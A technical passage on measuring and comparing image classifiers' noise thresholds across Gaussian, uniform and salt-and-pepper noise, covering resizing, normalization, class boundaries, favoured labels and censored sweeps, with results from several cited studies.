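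The difference could come from whether the tester added noise before or after enlarging the images. The transformer takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10 photographs have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. CIFAR-10-C contains noise at the original size, and enlarging the image turns each noisy pixel into a patch of about 49 pixels. If the tester enlarges the image first, each of those 49 pixels gets its own noise. The noise averaged over the patch then has only a seventh of the standard deviation, although σ and the RMS change per pixel are the same. The noise settings for the first test do not specify the order.

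These figures cannot establish which noise this transformer tolerates better, because the answer depends on which Gaussian result is used. Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.10 looks much worse than Gaussian noise if the comparison is with the 91.5% result. But it lowered accuracy only about six points further than the Gaussian noise behind the 68.3% result, despite having nearly twice the RMS change, so Gaussian noise might be more damaging at equal RMS change.

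### Why equal RMS change does not mean equal noise

RMS change is a good common scale for a linear classifier that uses many pixels. Noise changes the classifier's score by the sum of many small, independent contributions. This sum is approximately normal for all three noise families, and its spread depends only on the RMS change and the classifier's weights. The three families therefore give nearly the same threshold in RMS terms, apart from the effects of the pull towards grey and any sharing of noise across channels.

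The noises remain very different. The table compares them on a plain mid-grey colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, at levels that each give an RMS change of 0.1.

| Noise | Share of values changed | Average absolute change | Largest change in a typical draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = 0.173 | 100% | 0.087 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 100% | 0.080 | 0.37 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.04 | 4% | 0.020 | 0.50 |

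Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so a few of them can add up to as much as many small ones. A tester who matched the average absolute change instead would pair σ = 0.1 with p = 0.16, which produces four times as many specks as matching the squared change. Neither choice is wrong, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which noise a classifier withstands better.

The differences affect the threshold when a label depends on only a few pixels. For example, a classifier might look at a single pixel and answer "bright" if its value is above 0.5. If the pixel's value is 0.8, it must fall by more than 0.3 to flip the label. The calculated thresholds for two required flip shares follow, with the RMS change before clipping.

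| Noise | Threshold at q = 1.5% | RMS change | Threshold at q = 25% | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper | p = 0.03 | 0.10 | p = 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.14 | 0.14 | σ = 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Uniform | a = 0.31 | 0.18 | a = 0.60 | 0.35 |

At q = 1.5%, the classifier is most sensitive to salt-and-pepper noise, because even a rare speck can produce the required change, whereas uniform noise cannot flip the label until a exceeds 0.3. At q = 25%, the classifier is most sensitive to uniform noise. So even on a common scale, the order of the noise families depends on the required flip share. Real networks fall between the two extremes, since their first layers respond to small patches but their outputs depend on the whole image.

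Two types of noise with equal RMS change can differ in visibility. Salt-and-pepper specks at p = 0.04 stand out, but they leave 96% of the pixels intact, and a simple filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes most of them. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 is less conspicuous at any one point but changes every pixel. To compare classifiers with people, the tester has to measure human accuracy separately for each type of noise.

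### Reporting the distance instead of the setting

Cyranka and colleagues measured the distance between each noisy image and its original instead of using conversion formulas. They compared convolutional networks with a classifier based on Mapper, a method that summarises the shape of a dataset as a graph. They tested both on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur. Because the same noise setting produces a range of distances, depending on the image and the random draw, they plotted accuracy against the measured distance.

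This puts all three kinds of noise on one axis and automatically accounts for clipping. Their plots go up to a length of about 5, which is an RMS change of 0.18 on these 784-pixel images. For salt-and-pepper noise on a typical MNIST digit, that corresponds to a p of about 0.07. For Gaussian noise, it corresponds to a σ between 0.18, if clipping removes nothing, and 0.25, if the image is entirely black.

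The method tests too few small distances. Cyranka and colleagues spaced their tests at even intervals of the noise setting, and they attribute flat stretches in their curves to this choice. For both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, the squared distance is roughly proportional to the setting, so only about a quarter of the tests fall in the lower half of the distance range. Choosing the distances first and then scaling the noise to match avoids this problem.

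Even at equal distances, the noises had different effects. Under every noise, the best version of the Mapper classifier kept a larger share of its correct answers than the convolutional network did, although it started with lower accuracy. Its advantage was greatest for blur on MNIST and for Gaussian noise on Fashion-MNIST, and the researchers could not explain why.

### How much the assumed noise changes the result

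Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, compared several kinds of noise under the same limit on how much any pixel value could change, which in most tests was 16/255, or about 0.063. They measured the share of noise draws that leave a correct label correct. Besides uniform and Gaussian noise, they used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and more outliers than Gaussian noise, and a learned noise designed to flip as many labels as possible. They also measured accuracy under mild salt-and-pepper noise, which was not held to this limit. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, as shares of the images that each network labelled correctly without noise.

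| Network | Uniform | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 69.0% | 58.7% |
| WideResNet50 | 88.2% | 82.9% | 77.2% | 58.9% |
| ResNet50 | 86.8% | 80.7% | 76.4% | 58.9% |
| VGG16 | 83.5% | 75.9% | 78.3% | 52.1% |

The four networks rank in the same order under uniform and Gaussian noise, with ResNet18 first and VGG16 last. Under salt-and-pepper noise, those two swap places. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 also came first under uniform and Gaussian noise and last under salt-and-pepper noise. The noise levels were not matched, and rankings can change with the level, so part of the reversal may reflect the amount of noise. The result is still a strong reason not to use a Gaussian test to predict which network will be most robust to salt-and-pepper noise.

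The three standard additive noises differed by at most 8 points, and some of this difference may come from the strength of the noise rather than its shape. Uniform noise with a half-width of 0.063 has an RMS change of 0.036, but other noises within the same limit can reach 0.063. Wang and colleagues do not give the scale of their Gaussian noise, so readers cannot separate the effect of its shape from that of its strength.

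The learned noise made a much larger difference. The abstract of the first version reported estimates up to 40% lower under learned noise than under common noises. In the later version, the largest gap is 42 percentage points, for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. In that test, 95.2% of draws kept the correct label under uniform noise and 53.2% did under the learned noise.

The learned noise is much closer to an attack, so that gap does not measure how much Gaussian and uniform thresholds differ. A small network sets the centres and spreads of several Gaussian distributions, draws a coarse pattern from them and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, which makes neighbouring pixels change together. In the version used for the table, the noise also depends on the image and its true label. Wang and colleagues prove that when the size limit is the only restriction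 on the distribution, the worst possible noise is as damaging as the best adversarial attack.

The estimate also depends on how well the search works. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with noise that does not depend on the image, the first version of the work gave a worst-case figure of 95.2% and the later version gave 73.3%. In theory, letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise this figure, but in the later version it rose to 84.2%, so the search had not found the worst noise. The true minimum may be lower than any of these figures. The method is most useful when a tester knows how large the noise can be but not what form it will take.

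### What a fair comparison reports

A fair comparison uses the same images, the same required flip share and the same rule for counting flips in every noise family. For each family, the tester reports the threshold in its own units so that others can reproduce the noise. The tester also reports the RMS change that noise at this threshold causes after clipping. The share of values changed and the largest change show how the change is distributed across the image. For colour images, the report should also state whether the channels share their noise and whether the tester added it before or after resizing.

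The scale a tester reports can determine which noise a classifier appears to handle best. Suppose a classifier's thresholds on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph are σ = 0.12 for Gaussian noise, a = 0.21 for uniform noise and p = 0.12 for salt-and-pepper noise. Before clipping, the RMS changes are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.19, so the classifier withstands about 1.6 times as much salt-and-pepper noise as Gaussian or uniform noise. By average absolute change, however, it withstands less salt-and-pepper noise, about 0.06 per value compared with about 0.10 for the other two.

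## What noise levels have flipped real classifiers?

In 2017, salt-and-pepper noise at an average level of about p = 0.14 was enough to change all the labels Google's image-recognition service gave a photograph. In 2018, an ordinary network for handwritten digits failed at a median Gaussian noise level of about σ = 0.25. Both results are true thresholds, because the testers raised the noise on each image until the output changed. Most other studies report only accuracy or confidence at fixed noise levels.

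### Thresholds for individual images

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Cloud Vision, an online service that returns a list of labels for an image. They added salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ImageNet photographs, starting at p = 0.05 and raising p in steps of 0.05 until the labels were completely different from those for the clean image. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every image. On photographs with the same range of brightness as CIFAR-10, 14.25% noise produces an RMS change of about 0.21.

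This stopping rule is stricter than stopping when the top label changes. If the top label changes from "gazelle" to "antelope", the sweep continues. The rule also requires someone to judge whether two sets of labels are related. For one gazelle photograph, the original labels included "wildlife" and "fauna". With 10% noise, the service returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower", which the researchers counted as unrelated.

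The steps were coarse relative to the average of 14.25%, which is less than three steps above zero. Smaller steps would probably have given a lower average.

Hosseini and colleagues ran the same sweep on 40 portraits and found that the service stopped detecting a face at an average noise level of 23.8%. This does not necessarily mean that faces are more robust to noise than other subjects, because the criterion for portraits was a missed face, while the criterion for other images was a list of unrelated labels. Strong enough Gaussian noise also changed the output every time, but the researchers did not report the levels.

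Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured thresholds for six digit classifiers. They used Foolbox's noise attacks as a baseline for stronger attacks, and recorded the size of the noise in the image instead of the noise setting. Gaussian noise was measured by the Euclidean length of the change, and salt-and-pepper noise by the number of changed pixels. They reported median thresholds, counting an image as 0 if the classifier got it wrong without noise and as infinite if the attack failed to flip it.

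| Classifier | Median length of Gaussian noise | RMS change | Median pixels changed by salt-and-pepper noise | Share of the 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 5.2 | 0.19 | 44 | 5.6% |
| Convolutional network, black-and-white input | 3.4 | 0.12 | 44 | 5.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | infinite | – | 161 | 20.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.4 | 0.19 | 13.5 | 1.7% |
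| Analysis by synthesis | 10.9 | 0.39 | 182.5 | 23.3% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white input | 5.6 | 0.20 | 158.5 | 20.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Schott and colleagues introduced analysis by synthesis, which trains a separate image-generating model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. This method had the highest salt-and-pepper threshold and the highest finite Gaussian threshold, but a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

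The noise lengths for the two classifiers with black-and-white input are not comparable with the others. These classifiers turn every pixel fully black or white before processing the image, so a change matters only if it moves a pixel past mid-grey. After each successful attack, the researchers removed the noise that had no effect on the label, which shortened the recorded length.

For the ordinary network, the median length of 5.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.25, because clipping removes almost half of the squared noise on a digit that is mostly black. The 44 changed pixels correspond to a p of about 0.10, because about half of the specks that land on black pixels are black and so change nothing.

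These thresholds do not fit the simple formula for a flat boundary. The shortest perturbation that any attack found for the ordinary network had a median length of 1.1. If the boundary were flat and 1.1 away, Gaussian noise at the q = 1.5% threshold would have a length of about 14, or about 10 after clipping, but the measured median was 5.2.

Clipping may explain part of this difference, because at σ = 0.25 it brightens a black background by 0.10 on average. Over the roughly 630 black pixels of a typical digit, this shifts the image by a distance of about 2.5. The shift is nearly the same in every draw, so it can move an image across the boundary even when the random part of the noise would not.

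The adversarially trained network was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. It had almost the same Gaussian threshold as the ordinary network, but it failed after less than a third as many salt-and-pepper specks. This is probably because such a network can learn to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes but not a speck that turns a black pixel white.

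### People and networks

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, searched for thresholds by starting with the strongest noise. Eight people and three networks sorted photographs into eight easy classes, such as butterflies and elephants. The researchers added Gaussian noise to 80 of the photographs at five levels, from none to σ = 200 on the scale from 0 to 255 (0.78 on the scale from 0 to 1), and blurred another 80. People saw each image for a tenth of a second, too short for eye movements.

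If a person or network misclassified an image, Dodge and Karam showed it again later at a lower noise level. Once the answer was right, they assumed it would also be right at all lower levels and stopped testing that image. This procedure finds the strongest tested noise at which each image is still recognisable, but they published the results as accuracy curves.

People and networks classified clean images almost equally well. On noisy or blurred images, people did much better than networks trained only on clean images.

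Testing from strong noise to weak noise may have helped people more than networks, because an image guessed correctly at one level counts as correct at all lower levels. With eight classes, a person who guesses at random at three levels has a 33% chance of being right at least once. A network that gives every very noisy image the same label is right for only one image in eight, no matter how many such levels it is tested on. Dodge and Karam found that the networks trained on clean images did tend to choose a single class under strong distortion.

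Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in a larger comparison, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by never showing a person the same image twice. They collected 82,880 human answers across twelve kinds of image change. In the noise experiment, five people sorted greyscale photographs into 16 categories at eight levels of uniform noise, with half-widths from 0 to 0.9. Each person saw 160 images per level, each for a fifth of a second. The paper reports the results as accuracy curves.

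People were more accurate under noise than all three networks in the study, and their lead was larger than under milder changes such as low contrast. The noise levels are hard to compare with those in other studies because the researchers first reduced the contrast of every image to 30%. This prevented clipping at noise half-widths up to 0.35, but it made the noise about 3.3 times as strong relative to the differences between pixels.

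One of the networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every image under strong uniform noise. In their 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues had found that three networks increasingly favoured a few categories as the noise grew. They suggested that the networks might treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

In such a network, a photograph of a bottle may keep or regain its label under strong noise, as in the earlier carpet example. A tester can check for this by classifying images of pure noise, and can then report the thresholds for the favoured label separately.

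The networks in these comparisons date from 2014 and 2015, so the results do not show how people compare with current classifiers.

### Accuracy and confidence at fixed noise levels

Some of the lowest noise levels linked to errors appear in *Analyzing the Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks against Image Degradation* (2016). Aghdam, Heravi and Puig reported mistakes with random Gaussian noise at σ = 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 (0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1), which is barely visible. In a separate experiment, they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the smallest harmful change to an image.

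One study tested networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST and German traffic signs at twelve noise levels from σ = 1 to σ = 40, with 150 draws per level for every test image. These data would have been enough to estimate a threshold for each image, but the study published only scatter plots and accuracy pooled over all levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.95% without noise to 64.36% with it. On MNIST it fell only from 98.98% to 98.51%, although the paper describes the MNIST network as particularly sensitive.

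The mistakes at σ = 1 are weak evidence of low thresholds. The researchers added noise to every test image, including the 21% of CIFAR-10 images that the network already misclassified. Most of those would still be wrong at σ = 1 without any flip. To find the flips, a tester would have to compare the network's label for each noisy image with its label for the clean one.

In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) measured the probability that noise changes a network's label, as well as the network's accuracy. In their main test, on three networks that distinguish 200 bird species, turning 4% of the pixel values black cut accuracy by about 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and by about 10% for VGG19.

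AlexNet was also sensitive to noise in brightness, which cut its accuracy on photographs of flowers from 86.96% to 43.6% at σ = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.063 on a 0 to 1 scale). Independent noise in the red, green and blue values reduced accuracy less. This fits the earlier example of a linear classifier that responds only to brightness.

Rodner and colleagues also found a way to predict an image's sensitivity without adding any noise. They calculate the gradient F of one of the network's output scores, which takes a single backward pass through the network. For Gaussian noise, the variance of the score is then approximately

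σ²‖F‖².

For noise that turns pixels black with probability p, let vₖ be the predicted change in the score when pixel k turns black. The average squared change in the score is approximately

p²(Σvₖ)² + p(1 − p)Σvₖ².

The p² term comes from the average darkening of the image, which is the same in every draw. The other term comes from the random positions of the specks. If 1,000 pixels each lower the score by 0.01 when they turn black, then at p = 0.01 the darkening contributes about ten times as much to the squared change as the random positions do.

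The researchers compared these predictions with ten noisy copies of each bird image. The predictions were accurate for faint noise, such as σ = 1 on the 0–255 scale, and less accurate for stronger noise.

A large change in the score does not always flip the label. Suppose the top label's lead over its nearest rival varies under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the lead is 0.6 before noise is added, about 0.1% of draws flip the label, but if it is 0.1, about 31% do. Han and colleagues' later method uses this lead, so it can estimate flip probabilities.

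The most sensitive images tended to show objects with low contrast, while the least sensitive often had distinctive colour patterns. The network was highly confident about clean versions of the most sensitive images, which is further evidence that confidence is a poor guide to robustness.

A more recent measurement covers only confidence. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to help train image generators not to produce nude pictures. To check NudeNet, they added Gaussian noise to generated images. The detector's confidence fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68 at σ = 0.05, 0.51 at σ = 0.10 and 0.25 at σ = 0.15.

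These average confidences do not give the noise thresholds of individual images. If an image counts as nude when its confidence is above 0.5, a straight line between the measurements crosses that cutoff just above σ = 0.10. But an average of 0.51 could mean that every image scores about 0.51, or that half score near 1 and half near 0, and the images' thresholds would be very different in the two cases.

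NudeNet's scores still helped identify the images that mattered for training, even at noise levels that greatly reduced the detector's confidence. One existing training method left 510 failures among 4,000 generated images. Adding guidance from NudeNet reduced that number to 201 with clean images and to 308 with noise at σ = 0.15.

None of these studies measured per-image thresholds for a vision transformer or a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. For the transformer ViT-B/16, Athreya and Rosen reported accuracy at one level of each type of noise. The thresholds from 2017 and 2018 may therefore not be typical of current classifiers.

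### Training on noise and removing it

Training a network on the same noise used to test it can change the results more than any difference between ordinary networks described above. In January 2026, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reported training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of noisy images. They trained ten networks for each setting and tested them on clean images and on images with the same noise as in training.

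With salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2, networks trained only on clean images were right about 25% of the time. Adding this noise to 10% to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91%, close to the accuracy on clean images. These results imply that this noise flipped nearly three quarters of the correct labels before noise training and very few afterwards.

Adding Gaussian noise to as few as 5% of the training images produced a large improvement. Accuracy remained lower at the strongest noise level, σ = 0.5, than at σ = 0.1 or 0.3, even after training with noise.

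Older studies found smaller benefits. Dodge and Karam added noise or blur to half of the training images, which brought the networks close to human accuracy at most levels but not at the strongest. Aghdam and colleagues added 15 noisy copies of each image to the training set for their traffic-sign network. Its accuracy over all twelve noise levels rose from 93.23% to 96.08%, compared with 95.15% when they combined five ordinary networks.

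The studies disagree about how much training with noise reduces accuracy on clean images. Rodner and colleagues trained a bird classifier while randomly setting 10% of its input values to zero. This improved its accuracy under strong noise but reduced it on clean images, and they advised against such training unless the test images are very noisy. In the German study, accuracy on clean images fell by only one or two percentage points, even when all the training images had salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2. The tasks may explain the difference, because telling 200 bird species apart requires finer details than telling ten broad classes apart.

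Another option is to remove the noise before classification. Hosseini and colleagues filtered their noisy photographs and found that Cloud Vision then returned mostly the same labels as for the clean ones, so the noisy images still held enough information to be labelled correctly. Rodner and colleagues found that a mild blur helped when more than 2% of the pixel values were black but reduced accuracy on clean images. Hosseini and colleagues had matched their filter to the noise, which is harder when the type of noise is unknown.

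Similarly, training a network on one kind of noise may not make it robust to another. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several image changes, and each network did better than people on the change it was trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two noises look alike to people.

Training on many kinds of image change did not prepare networks for noise left out of their training. The researchers trained two more networks on eight kinds of change each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. On the noise they had not seen, these networks were right only 11% to 14% of the time. Chance was about 6%, and networks trained on that noise scored above 70%.

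## Can thresholds be compared across datasets and models?

Noise thresholds from different models are comparable only if the testers used the same images, added the noise at the same stage and applied the same rule to images whose predicted label never flips. Between datasets, a difference in thresholds may come from the size, contrast or labels of the images rather than from the classifiers.

### Image size

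The length of the noise is about σ√D, so the same σ produces longer noise in a larger image. If a classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has the same σ threshold as an MNIST classifier, its threshold measured by length is about 14 times as high.

Image size also affects comparisons of σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows a photograph of a hummingbird at two resolutions, with noise of the same σ added to both. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one.

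Extra pixels can raise a classifier's σ threshold in the same way. Suppose one version of a photograph has twice the width and height of another. A change to the small version corresponds to a change in the large one that repeats each pixel's change over a block of 2 by 2 pixels, which doubles its Euclidean length. If the classifier responds only to the averages of these blocks, the boundary distance δ and the σ threshold both double.

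### Resizing

Most networks take images of one fixed size, so software shrinks larger photographs first. Averaging four independent noise values divides their variance by four, so averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves σ. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in simulations. Halving the width and height left 25% of the noise energy (the average squared noise), and quartering them left 6.2%. By the same rule, shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels per side leaves about 34% of the energy, or 58% of σ.

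A network can therefore appear more robust only because the tester added the noise before shrinking the image. The size of the effect depends on the resizing method. The table gives calculated thresholds, ignoring clipping, for noise added to a photograph four times as wide and four times as tall as the network's input. The network's threshold is σ = 0.10 when the tester adds the noise at the input size.

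| Resizing method | σ that reaches the network | Apparent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average all 16 pixels in each block | σ/4 | 0.40 |
| Average the 4 pixels nearest the centre | σ/2 | 0.20 |
| Keep 1 pixel of the 16 | σ | 0.10 |

The name of the method may not be enough to reproduce a result. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), different software tools produce different images for nominally the same method, which can distort measurements of robustness.

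Shrinking a noisy image can also change the character of the noise. With salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.04, averaging each block of four pixels into one leaves about 15% of the new pixels altered, most of them by only a quarter of the original change. Clipped Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2 makes a black area 0.08 brighter on average. Averaging halves the random scatter in that area from 0.12 to 0.06 but does not reduce the brightening.

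No stage for adding noise is neutral when comparing networks with different input sizes. Adding noise to the original photograph, before it is resized, favours the network that shrinks the photograph more. Adding noise after resizing favours the network with the larger input, which has more pixels to average over. Adding it before resizing is appropriate when testing a complete camera system, because shrinking the photograph does protect the system from sensor noise.

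Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 ready-made networks on ImageNet, with σ between 0.2 and 0.44, and found that those with smaller inputs tended to be more robust to noise. In one pair of similar vision transformers, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 60.9% with 224-pixel inputs and from 84.2% to 54.9% with 384-pixel inputs. In some other pairs, the two sizes were almost equally accurate under noise. Their explanation, that shrinking a photograph removes noise, applies only to noise present before it is resized.

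### Pixel scaling

Many networks *normalize* their input, which means they subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If a tester states σ on the normalized scale, readers need that divisor to convert it to the scale from 0 to 1. The table uses three common sets of these constants that Kim and colleagues list.

| Constants | Divisor | Raw σ when the normalized σ is 0.1 |
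|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| CLIP | 0.261 to 0.276 | 0.026 to 0.028 |
| ImageNet | 0.224 to 0.229 | 0.022 to 0.023 |

The same stated level is thus more than twice as much noise with the Inception constants as with the ImageNet ones.

The choice of constants can also change a network's real robustness. Kim and colleagues trained CLIP networks, which had first learned from images paired with text, to recognise cat and dog breeds. Under the same noise on the original scale, one of these networks classified 54.0% of test images correctly with the CLIP constants and 75.6% with the Inception constants. For a network that had learned from labelled images, the same change raised accuracy only from 88.2% to 89.2%.

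They attribute the vulnerability to the smaller divisors, which raise an upper limit on the network's sensitivity by a factor of up to 1.91 if the rest of the network stays the same. But a network can offset a smaller divisor with smaller weights, so the divisors alone do not determine its threshold.

### Contrast, labels and the distance between classes

Low contrast brings images closer together and usually closer to a decision boundary. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through plain grey, halving an image's contrast halves both δ and the threshold. Networks also differ in how well they classify low-contrast images without noise. When Geirhos and colleagues reduced contrast to 1% in their 2017 study, AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell to chance (6.25%), while VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of images correctly. A dataset of faint images may therefore disadvantage some networks more than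 others.

More labels mean more boundaries that noise can cross, which can lower the threshold. Suppose every rival label has a flat boundary at distance δ, and these boundaries are all at right angles to each other. The threshold at q = 1.5% is then 0.46δ with one rival label, 0.34δ with nine and 0.24δ with 999. The effect is usually smaller, because most rival labels have boundaries farther away than the nearest one.

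Broader labels remove some of the flips. ImageNet has over a hundred labels for dog breeds, and noise that changes the predicted label from one breed to another counts as a flip. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues grouped ImageNet labels into 16 broad categories and added up the network's probabilities within each, so confusing two breeds did not change the answer.

The distance between classes also limits how high thresholds can be. A straight line between two correctly classified images with different labels must cross a boundary, so at least one of the images is no farther from a boundary than half the distance between them. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance between the closest images of different classes in several datasets. The last column below gives the threshold that at least one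 image of each closest pair cannot exceed, assuming a flat boundary and q = 1.5%.

| Dataset | Labels | Smallest distance between classes | Highest σ threshold for one of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.03 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 5.24 | 1.21 |

These limits apply to the closest pair, not to the average image. Still, they show that no classifier with a flat boundary can have a threshold of 0.3 for every image on the traffic signs, even if it makes no mistakes on clean images. Risse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about deliberately chosen perturbations. Withstanding a change of 0.3 to every pixel is a reasonable goal on MNIST, but on the traffic signs a change of 0.07 can turn one image into another with a different label.

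### Choosing the test images

Many testers measure thresholds only for images that the classifier labels correctly without noise. If they do this separately for two models, they score the models on different sets of images. In this invented example with five images, model A misclassifies the two hardest without noise, and model B labels all five correctly.

| Image | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
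|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4 | wrong without noise | 0.08 |
| 5 | wrong without noise | 0.07 |
| Mean over correct images | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Model B withstands more noise than model A on every image that both classify correctly, but B's mean threshold is lower because it includes two hard images that A misclassified. On the three shared images, the means are 0.28 for A and 0.30 for B. Counting A's errors as thresholds of zero, as Ford and colleagues do, gives means of 0.17 for A and 0.21 for B.

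When a tester compares many models on shared images, each additional model can remove images from the set, until only easy ones remain. The tester should therefore also report how many images are left and how accurate each model is on the full set of clean images.

Clean accuracy also shows whether a model became more robust to noise but less accurate without it, as happened with the blur that Rodner and colleagues tested. Such a change can appear as an improvement in a measure based only on the change caused by noise.

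Kim and colleagues rank all their models by accuracy with and without noise, and treat a rise in rank under noise as a sign of robustness. One vision transformer that divides images into 32-by-32-pixel patches rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th. A version with 16-by-16-pixel patches rose only 375 places, from 862nd to 487th, even though it was more accurate both without noise (79.2% against 74.9%) and with it (62.2% against 58.4%).

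### The favoured class

Networks often give the same label to nearly every image of pure noise. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a CIFAR-10 network labelled almost all random noise "bird". Retraining from a different random start and switching to the VGG-16 architecture did not change this. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled all the noise "cat", and one trained on planes and dogs labelled 99.7% of it "plane".

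Strong noise can similarly lead a network to give most photographs the same label. In 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, with uniform noise of width 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". The most common labels varied between networks and between types of image change, and they did not simply match how common each category was in the training data.

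*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial explanation. As images become less like the training data, the signals in a network's later layers tend to weaken. The network's output then depends mostly on constants learned during training, and approaches the same set of probabilities for every image. These probabilities are often close to each label's share of the training data.

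This seems to conflict with the findings of Geirhos and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so the explanation predicts a probability of about 10% for each label. Nearly equal probabilities can still produce a strong favourite, because if "bird" always gets 11% and the others slightly less, "bird" is the top label every time.

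The explanation does not fit ResNet-152, which labelled very noisy photographs "bottle" in the 2018 study. If its probabilities had been nearly equal across the ImageNet labels, adding them up within categories would have favoured "dog", which includes many breeds. Dai also found that "bird" did not have the largest constant in the network's last layer. This does not rule out the explanation of Kang and colleagues, because constants in earlier layers also affect the output.

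The main problem in comparing noise thresholds is that an image with the favoured label may never flip, however strong the noise. Suppose a classifier favours "bird", no bird image flips at any noise level up to σ = 1, and every other image flips at σ = 0.2. If the tester records a threshold of 1 for each bird image, the mean threshold is 0.28 on a dataset with 10% birds and 0.60 on one with 50%, although the classifier is the same.

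Baidu's blending search can also fail because of the favoured class. If 99.7% of noise pictures have the same label as the original image, the 1,000 draws include at least one with a different label about 95% of the time. If all 1,000 have the original's label, the code issues a warning and continues with the last picture, which does not change the label at full strength.

A few hundred noise images are enough to identify the favoured class before the main test. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* used a million noise images on an MNIST network, but for a different purpose. The noise should be the same kind as in the threshold test, because the favoured class can depend on the kind of noise.

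### Images that never flip

Suppose four images have thresholds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a fifth has not flipped when the sweep ends at σ = 1. The fifth image's threshold is censored, so the average depends on how the tester handles it.

| Treatment of the fifth image | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Record it as 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Record it as infinite, as Franceschi and colleagues do | infinite | 0.15 |

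Suppose the predicted label for one of five images has not flipped when the noise sweep ends at σ = 1. Leaving that image out of the mean threshold removes the most robust image and makes the classifier look worse. Recording its threshold as 1 makes the mean depend on where the sweep ended. If the tester extends the sweep to σ = 2 and the label still does not flip, the mean rises from 0.30 to 0.50 without any change in the classifier.

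The median threshold of all five images is 0.15 in either case, because it depends only on the third-lowest threshold. The median can be calculated as long as fewer than half of the images are censored. If three of the five had never flipped, the tester could say only that the median was above 1. The median does not show how many images are censored, so the tester should also report that share.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before some patients have died. *Computational Pathology* (2016) calls such data *right-censored* and describes the usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Applied to noise, it estimates the share of images still unflipped at level σ as

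S(σ) = product of (1 − dⱼ/rⱼ) over all levels σⱼ up to σ,

where dⱼ is the number of images that flip at level σⱼ, and rⱼ is the number still unflipped and under test just before it.

If every sweep ends at the same level, the formula just gives the share of images that have not flipped. It becomes useful when some sweeps end early. Suppose three images flip at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, a fourth has not flipped when its sweep ends at 0.12, and a fifth has not flipped by 1. The estimate falls to 80% at 0.05 and 60% at 0.10. Only two images are still under test just before 0.20, and one of them flips, so the estimate halves to 30%. Leaving out the fourth image would give 25%, and counting it as flipped would give 20%.

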